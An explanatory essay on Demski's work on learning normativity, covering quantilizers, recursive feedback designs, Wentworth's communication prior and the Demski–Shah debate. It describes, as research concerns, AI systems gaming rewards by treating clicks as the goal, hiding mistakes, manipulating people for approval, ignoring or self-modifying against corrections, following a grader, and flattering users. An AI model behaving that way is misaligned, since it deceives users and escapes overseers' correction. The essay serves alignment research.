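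Process-level feedback is about how a system reached an answer, not the answer itself. Demski argues that people need it to prevent wireheading and manipulation. A reinforcement learner predicts its rewards best if it attributes them to whatever physically delivers them, such as a button. For the drafting assistant, that would be the person's click. When the person clicks carelessly, the hypothesis that they want good drafts predicts wrongly, while the hypothesis that clicks are the goal does not. More clicks therefore favour the wrong hypothesis, so the person has to object to the reasoning behind it. To do that, people would need much better tools for seeing how a system reasons.

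### Why striking out hypotheses falls short

Bayesian learning seems to allow this kind of feedback already, because a person can rule out a hypothesis. Suppose the assistant has four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, each with probability 1/4. A and B share the defect of treating clicks as the goal. Under A, the assistant would hide the mistakes in its drafts, and under B, it would put at the top of the screen the draft it expects the person to choose.

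A person inspects hypothesis A and strikes it out because of a defect. Bayes' rule sets A's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by 3/4, so hypothesis B's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3 even though B has the same defect.

The same thing happens in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs a higher prior. When people reject one program, each surviving program that starts with the same code gains probability, just as B did, although we might hope the rejection would count against it. People would have to find and reject every harmful program separately.

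The assistant could do better if it also considered whether the defect is grounds for rejection. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to the defect being grounds for rejection. B's probability then starts at 1/8, because B is viable only if the defect isn't grounds for rejection. Suppose also that the person is certain to strike out A if the defect is grounds for rejection, and has a 10% chance of striking it out for some other reason if it isn't. When the person strikes out A, the probability that the defect is grounds for rejection rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, and B's probability falls to 0.03.

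But the part of the assistant that now judges defects can be wrong too. *Four Motivations* considers a system with two levels, in which upper hypotheses predict which lower ones are harmful. People can label the lower hypotheses but cannot give feedback on the reasoning in the upper ones, which are just as likely to be harmful. A third level would have the same problem.

Demski therefore wants hypotheses that evaluate each other and themselves, but it isn't clear how to update them. An observation changes the probability of each hypothesis in the usual way, but that changes how much weight its evaluations of the others should have, which changes the probabilities again. Demski suspects that such a system would have to break Bayes' rule. One reader suggested a simpler system that logs its thoughts and has a component that reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including the component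 itself. Demski agreed that meeting this requirement alone might not take years. Meeting it together with all the others is harder, because solutions that work separately may not combine.

### Quantilizers

Demski built both designs from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI had introduced in 2015. A quantilizer uses a value function V that scores options, a safe distribution S over options, and a fraction q. It ranks the options by V, keeps the best fraction q of S, and picks an option from that fraction at random. If S describes what people ordinarily do, the quantilizer picks an unusually good action from the ordinary range.

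Suppose S contains 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which is catastrophic. The probability of catastrophe under S is then c = 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the 100 plans that V scores highest. If the catastrophic plan is one of them, the quantilizer picks it with probability 1/100, and otherwise it never does. A system that always took the top plan would choose the catastrophic one if V ranked it first.

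The general bound works in the same way. Keeping only a fraction q of S can multiply the probability of any option by at most 1/q. The total probability of all the catastrophic options is therefore at most

c/q.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad V is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the same limit for costs in general. The expected cost is at most 10 times that of an action chosen at random from S when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. Quantilizing is the best of the methods that stay within this limit.

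But the guarantee depends heavily on S. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when the ordinary actions in S tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Quantilizers appealed to Demski because they never rely fully on their value function, which suits a world without perfect loss functions.

### A package that selects packages

Somebody still has to supply V, S and q. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski has quantilizers supply all three, and lets those quantilizers get their own inputs from further quantilizers. To fit every level into one object, the design uses packages, each containing an output (such as a draft), a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction q. It works as follows:

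1. Start with a probability distribution over packages.
2. Draw three packages independently. Take V from one, S from another and q from the third.
3. Quantilize with these to select a new package.
4. Do this many times to get a new distribution over packages, then repeat the whole process with that distribution.
5. Stop when another round makes no difference, and use the output of a package drawn from the result.

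The result is a stationary distribution, as in the infinite tower described earlier, but here the starting distribution can affect it too.

An example with coins, based on one that Demski mentions, shows how. In each round, we toss a coin twice and record a 1 if the tosses differ and a 0 if they match. If the coin gives a share p of ones, the share in the next round is 2p(1 − p). Starting from 0.9, the share goes to 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.49 and then settles at 0.5. Starting from all zeros or all ones, the share is zero in every later round, but an even mixture of ones and zeros stays at 0.5. So we can't find the result for a mixture by combining the results for its parts, and the system has to track its uncertainty about entire starting distributions instead of individual starting packages.

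The system learns by changing the probabilities it assigns to starting distributions. If a person rejects a package, every starting distribution that tends to produce that package becomes less probable. People can reject a package for its draft, its value function or its safe distribution. They can also teach value functions to inspect the code of other packages and give suspicious code a very low score. In principle, people can therefore correct the system at every level, but a single update could require running an enormous tree of quantilizers many times. The system would also have to run untrusted code in order to evaluate it, and harmful code might do damage even if the system assigns it a very low probability.

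One of the two main flaws Demski found is that a fixed rule translates feedback into updates. The system can therefore learn better ways to interpret feedback but still respond to new feedback in the old way.

The other concerns the starting distribution. It might contain mostly harmful packages, which select innocent-looking packages with subtle bugs and then disappear. Objecting to the harmful packages later changes nothing, because none remain in the stationary distribution. People could remove them from the starting distribution one at a time, but the system could not learn to reject similar ones, because the starting distribution is in effect a top level, with nothing above it to learn from. Demski's proposed fix was to assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions, but nobody knew how to find those distributions without running the possibly harmful code.

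### Treating feedback as a message

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different way to make feedback reinterpretable in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). The system assumes that the sender chose a message in order to tell it something, and infers what the sender meant by comparing that message with the others the sender could have chosen.

In Wentworth's example game, a sender has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle. The sender may use only one of three messages, and both players know this.

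| Message | Literal meaning | What the receiver should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | The circle | The circle |
| "My object is red" | The triangle or the circle, 1/2 each | The triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 1/3 each | The square |

A sender with the circle would have said "round", which identifies it with certainty, so "red" must mean the triangle. A sender with the square can't truthfully say "round" or "red", so the irrelevant remark about a pipe identifies the square. Further reasoning about what each player expects of the other doesn't change these answers. Wentworth states the condition they satisfy as

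P(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M").

X is what the sender means, "M" is the message, P₀ is the probability from the literal meaning alone, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The unknown P(X | "M") appears on both sides of the equation, so there may be many solutions. In one, the players could agree in advance that "red" means the circle. Starting from the literal meaning and repeating the calculation gives the answers in the table.

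For an AI, X would be what its developers want, and the messages would include its training data. Real people don't choose words perfectly, so a rough model of a person would replace the ideal sender. Wentworth adds that the AI could also treat its own source code as a message. Suppose a programmer swaps a plus and a minus sign, so that the assistant's code rewards mistakes. The assistant could infer that someone who wanted useful drafts would be very unlikely to write this on purpose, and do what the programmer intended. Inverse reward design interprets a written reward function in a similar way, but Wentworth's version applies to the whole program.

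Demski agreed that a system has to understand that people are trying to communicate, and that the package design lacked this. But starting there would hard-code one model of communication, which the system might never get beyond. Demski preferred to first work out how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication. If the system could reinterpret its own code, it might be able to replace the model, but Demski thought this would be very difficult.

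Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, replying that "we have essentially no theory to back that up". Wentworth had also written that the idea solves almost none of the central problems, because it still needs a good enough model of people and a good enough way to refer to their values. The idea does offer some tolerance for error, because the system can correct the remaining mistakes if the code and the model of people start out close enough to what their designers intended.

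### Systems that judge other systems

In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski replaced packages with question-answering systems. The same system can answer an ordinary question about a draft, supply a value function for judging other systems, and supply a safe distribution of systems to choose from. The design has four steps:

1. People provide an initial safe distribution over systems and an initial value function, which takes their feedback literally.
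2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. Two systems drawn independently from it provide the next value function and the next safe distribution, and the quantilizer runs again.
4. This repeats until another round makes no difference.

No system ever evaluates itself, and each round can improve on the last round's interpretation of human feedback. For example, if a person clicks "bad" on a good draft because the screen froze, the initial value function counts the click against every system that would have written that draft. Later value functions can account for the frozen screen and discount the click.

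Demski wanted the system to be able to reinterpret any comment without becoming able to ignore people. The literal first round is meant to ensure this. If people object to systems that dismiss complaints, those systems do badly in the first round, before any reinterpretation can protect them. People can also object to systems that don't penalise others for dismissing complaints. Their feedback would include labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable systems, and of individual steps in a system's reasoning.

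The practical version adds a distillation step after each round, in which developers train a faster model to approximate the new distribution. This step comes from iterated amplification, a method that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, developers train the model to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. The ideal version of iterated amplification is an enormous tree of people who can each pass questions on to others.

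Iterated amplification keeps a person in charge of every step. Demski thinks this may make it safer but may also limit what it can do, since people have to break each problem into parts they can handle. It also raises a problem with what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a system may use but which we have no way to train it to report. If a system learned a concept from huge amounts of data and no person could understand that concept, a tree of people could not safely use it.

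Recursive quantilization begins by imitating human reasoning but lets the system adopt any improvement that its human-taught standards support. Demski argues that if an approach of this kind can't use such concepts, no robustly aligned method can. That is a strong claim, and it assumes that the approach works. Demski acknowledges that people in Christiano's tree could also ask the tree how they ought to reason. It would be up to them to ask, though, and too many questions about questions could lead to an endless loop.

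The practical version also introduces a new danger because developers can't supply all their feedback at the start and have to add some between rounds. If they run too many rounds with too little feedback, the system may become confident that people are mistaken about something important and stop responding to their corrections. Demski suggests often restarting from scratch early in training, with all the new feedback included. Nobody knows how many rounds are safe for a given amount of feedback.

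### How repetition removes the guarantee

*Recursive Quantilizers II* ends with Demski's doubts about quantilizers. The most basic is that the bound c/q on the chance of catastrophe covers only one round. Suppose the initial safe distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe (c = 10⁻⁶) and each round keeps the best 1% (q = 0.01). If each round's output becomes the next round's safe distribution, the bound grows 100-fold each time.

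| Rounds | Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1 |

After three rounds the bound no longer excludes any level of risk. The real risk could be much lower, since it reaches the bound only if the value function ranks every catastrophic option in the top 1% each time. But counting on that means trusting the value function, and quantilizers were appealing because they didn't depend on its quality.

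Demski hoped that each round might get better at recognising catastrophes, and suggested in a comment that every round be required to at least halve the previous round's risk. If the first round has a risk of 10⁻⁴, the total over any number of rounds would stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the systems themselves would estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could ruin all the rounds after it.

Random errors can also accumulate, because each new system depends on two earlier ones. Suppose 1% of systems have bad values, and a new system is bad if either of the two it depends on is bad. If nothing corrects the errors, the share of bad systems is about 2% after one round and 72% after seven. If correction removes more than half of the new bad systems each round, the share shrinks. But finding the bad systems requires good value functions, which come from the same population of systems.

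Another difficulty is that good systems are rare. Suppose one in a billion systems in the safe distribution is capable and has the values people want. The quantilizer then needs a q of about 10⁻⁹ to have a good chance of finding one. Demski expects equally coherent systems with other values to be at least as common. If he is right, c is also at least 10⁻⁹, so the bound c/q is about 1 or more, which is useless even for a single round.

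One possible repair is to choose among small modifications of the current system instead of among random systems. Catastrophic changes might be rare among systems close to a good one. But a system could give nearly all the same answers and still differ on what its successor should value. A measure of closeness would therefore have to compare the systems' answers, their successors' answers, and so on, which brings back the regress. Demski concluded that quantilizers were probably the wrong starting point, but kept the requirements.

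### Are all those levels necessary?

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments described earlier on learning people's biases, questioned the requirements themselves in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. If people could give no useful feedback beyond the fifth level, Shah asked, would a system limited to five levels be enough? If not, what were the other levels for?

Demski replied that the system should be able to handle feedback at any level but doesn't need to receive it at every level. If people struggle with high levels only because they can't keep so many levels in mind, the system should work out what they would have said with better memories. Some feedback also applies at every level. A lesson about sound reasoning with probabilities, or about recognising manipulation, is as useful for judging a learning method as for judging a draft.

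Shah then asked how a comment on one level could affect the others. Demski answered that a compact system has to use some of the same internal parts to answer questions about different levels, so a correction to one level will tend to change the rest. Demski also said that each comment is an example of good judgement one level up. For example, if a person says that choices made in a hurry are weak evidence, the comment corrects the assistant's feedback model at level 2 and gives a level 3 method an example of a good correction.

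This explains how information could pass to higher levels, but not whether it stays accurate. People comment on only a few levels, so the system's beliefs about level 20 come largely from its assumption that the levels are alike. Sharing between levels can also spread faults, such as the preference for long answers in Wu and colleagues' model.

Shah also worried that if the order of feedback matters, early feedback could lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that came later. But if order doesn't matter, Shah couldn't see how the system would get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski's answer was to put all feedback into one pool and restart training whenever more arrives. The system interprets the whole pool literally in the first round, interprets it again in the second using what it learned in the first, and so on. The final interpretation then applies to old and new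 feedback alike. Restarting every time would take far too much computation, so Demski offered this only as an ideal to approximate. Shah still suspected that the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and the two left the point unresolved.

Shah's main alternative is much simpler and relies on a training method that makes a crude assumption about feedback but can still produce a system that interprets feedback well. Developers had already trained language models to summarise by assuming that people usually choose the better summary, with some random error. Shah thought the same method could teach a model to understand instructions as people intend them, and that the model could then apply this skill at every level. The remaining risk is that the model would learn something other than the intended concept.

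Demski doubted that the crude assumption would hold up in a much more capable system. The assumption implies that the best action is always the one people choose most often, which is false wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. Shah agreed and said that developers should improve the assumption as their systems improve.

Later evidence partly supports both of them. Language models trained on simple comparisons follow many instructions sensibly. But the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied followed its grader rather than what it had learned about its developers' wishes. It had learned a flexible but wrong way to interpret its situation, which is the remaining risk Shah described. A system that accepted feedback on its whole process might have let people correct this mistake.

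### How far a method has to scale

Demski and Shah disagreed most deeply about how capable a system the method has to work for. Demski wanted a method that would work at any level of capability and expected any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail eventually. Shah thought such a method increasingly unlikely, and wanted developers to be able to notice when theirs stopped working, fix it and continue. For example, they could let a system act only in situations on an approved list, have it fall back on a safe default everywhere else, and lengthen the list over time. If the list were too short, the system would fail to finish some tasks but would do no harm.

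Demski replied that a system slightly more capable than any human, with somewhat wrong values, could already do serious damage, for instance by quietly steering AI safety research in the wrong direction. Developers might also underestimate what a system can do. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, could imitate many kinds of people, including ones who knew less than it did, so its answers didn't reveal the limits of its ability. A safety method meant for systems five times as capable as a human is of little use if nobody can tell when a system has passed that point.

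Shah answered that before releasing a system, developers can inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help check later ones. Any harmful tendency that survived these checks would probably have little effect. Shah also expected some techniques to keep working as computing power and data grew by several orders of magnitude. No approach can be completely safe, because developers always have to specify something, even if only the code, and could get it wrong.

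AI companies have mostly worked as Shah recommended, revising their training methods and written specifications as problems appear. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Users could see the flattery for themselves, yet OpenAI found the problem only after release. This approach is reasonable for failures that people can see, but Demski's argument is strongest for hidden failures, such as a system that gives good answers for bad reasons.

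### What an openly revisable system still takes for granted

A commenter on *Normativity* argued that the project was contradictory, because a formal system that can revise everything about itself can't be constrained by any formal rule. Demski compared the goal to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware places few limits on what programs can do. Solomonoff induction can consider any program as a hypothesis, but it can never learn to stop using Bayes' rule to evaluate hypotheses. Demski instead wanted a fixed underlying learning system that could learn any way of choosing hypotheses.

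Like every other answer to the regress, Demski's keeps something fixed. Demski tries to make the fixed part as undemanding as possible, and the answer depends on a good start. Jérémy and the other reviewers point out that a system that examines itself will be highly sensitive to its initial prior, and that such systems may never agree with each other about feedback.

Wentworth described the trade-off in the discussion of the communication prior. If a system can override everything, it has no hard-coded assumptions to fall back on when something goes wrong. An assistant with a fixed rule never to hide drafts will obey it even if its other values change. If it can revise that rule too, people are relying on its judgement about when to revise it. Making more of a system correctable therefore helps only if the system starts close enough to what people want.

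### Complete feedback

Demski's later posts approach the same requirements without quantilizers. *Complete Feedback* (2024) uses logical induction, a method that sets probabilities through a simulated market. Programs called traders bet on statements, and those that bet well gain money and influence. Demski proposes letting the people who train the system add any trader they like. They can then give feedback on anything in the market, including another trader, because they can add one that predicts its bets and places the opposite ones.

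Demski contrasts complete feedback with partial feedback, where people can comment on only some of what the system believes. In reinforcement learning, people provide rewards, and no reward can count against the hypothesis that "good" means whatever people will reward. With complete feedback, they could oppose that hypothesis directly.

The system would accept all past feedback but wouldn't necessarily trust feedback that it expects to receive. It should learn not to trust approval that it could get only by manipulating people. Demski calls feedback legitimate if the system didn't get it through such manipulation. But a system with a mistaken idea of legitimacy might modify itself to ignore honest complaints. Demski leaves open whether any design can remove both the incentive to manipulate people and the incentive to stop listening to them. It is also unclear what could be guaranteed about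 how well such a system learns. Demski therefore presents complete feedback as necessary for safety, in a certain sense, but not sufficient.

One commenter objected that this kind of editing would work against the system's training. If the system is constantly adjusting to predict the world more accurately, and people insert a belief that makes its predictions worse, training may bypass the edit. Feedback would be safer if people used it only to choose between equally accurate predictions. For example, "I will stand up" and "I will stay seated" can each come true if the system acts on them, so choosing one doesn't conflict with accuracy.

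Demski replied that accuracy alone can't rule out hypotheses that use predictions to influence the world. The commenter thought developers could avoid such hypotheses by limiting the world model to a simpler form. The objection is serious for process-level feedback, because the hypothesis that clicks are the goal does predict clicks better than the hypothesis that the person wants good drafts. Cases like this are where people most need to overrule the training, and also where the training would most strongly counteract their corrections.

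*Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence*, added in 2025 to Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, combines prediction and evidence, which Bayesian learning keeps separate. This is useful for a learner without perfect feedback, which has to treat what people tell it as possibly wrong, much like its own predictions.

The 2026 systems that learn their own judges meet some of Demski's requirements in practice. Iacob and colleagues' system, for example, doesn't need any single judge to be perfect, but people still have to correct its fixed set of labelled examples from outside. Demski wanted the learner itself to be able to accept such corrections and apply them to other labels with the same fault.
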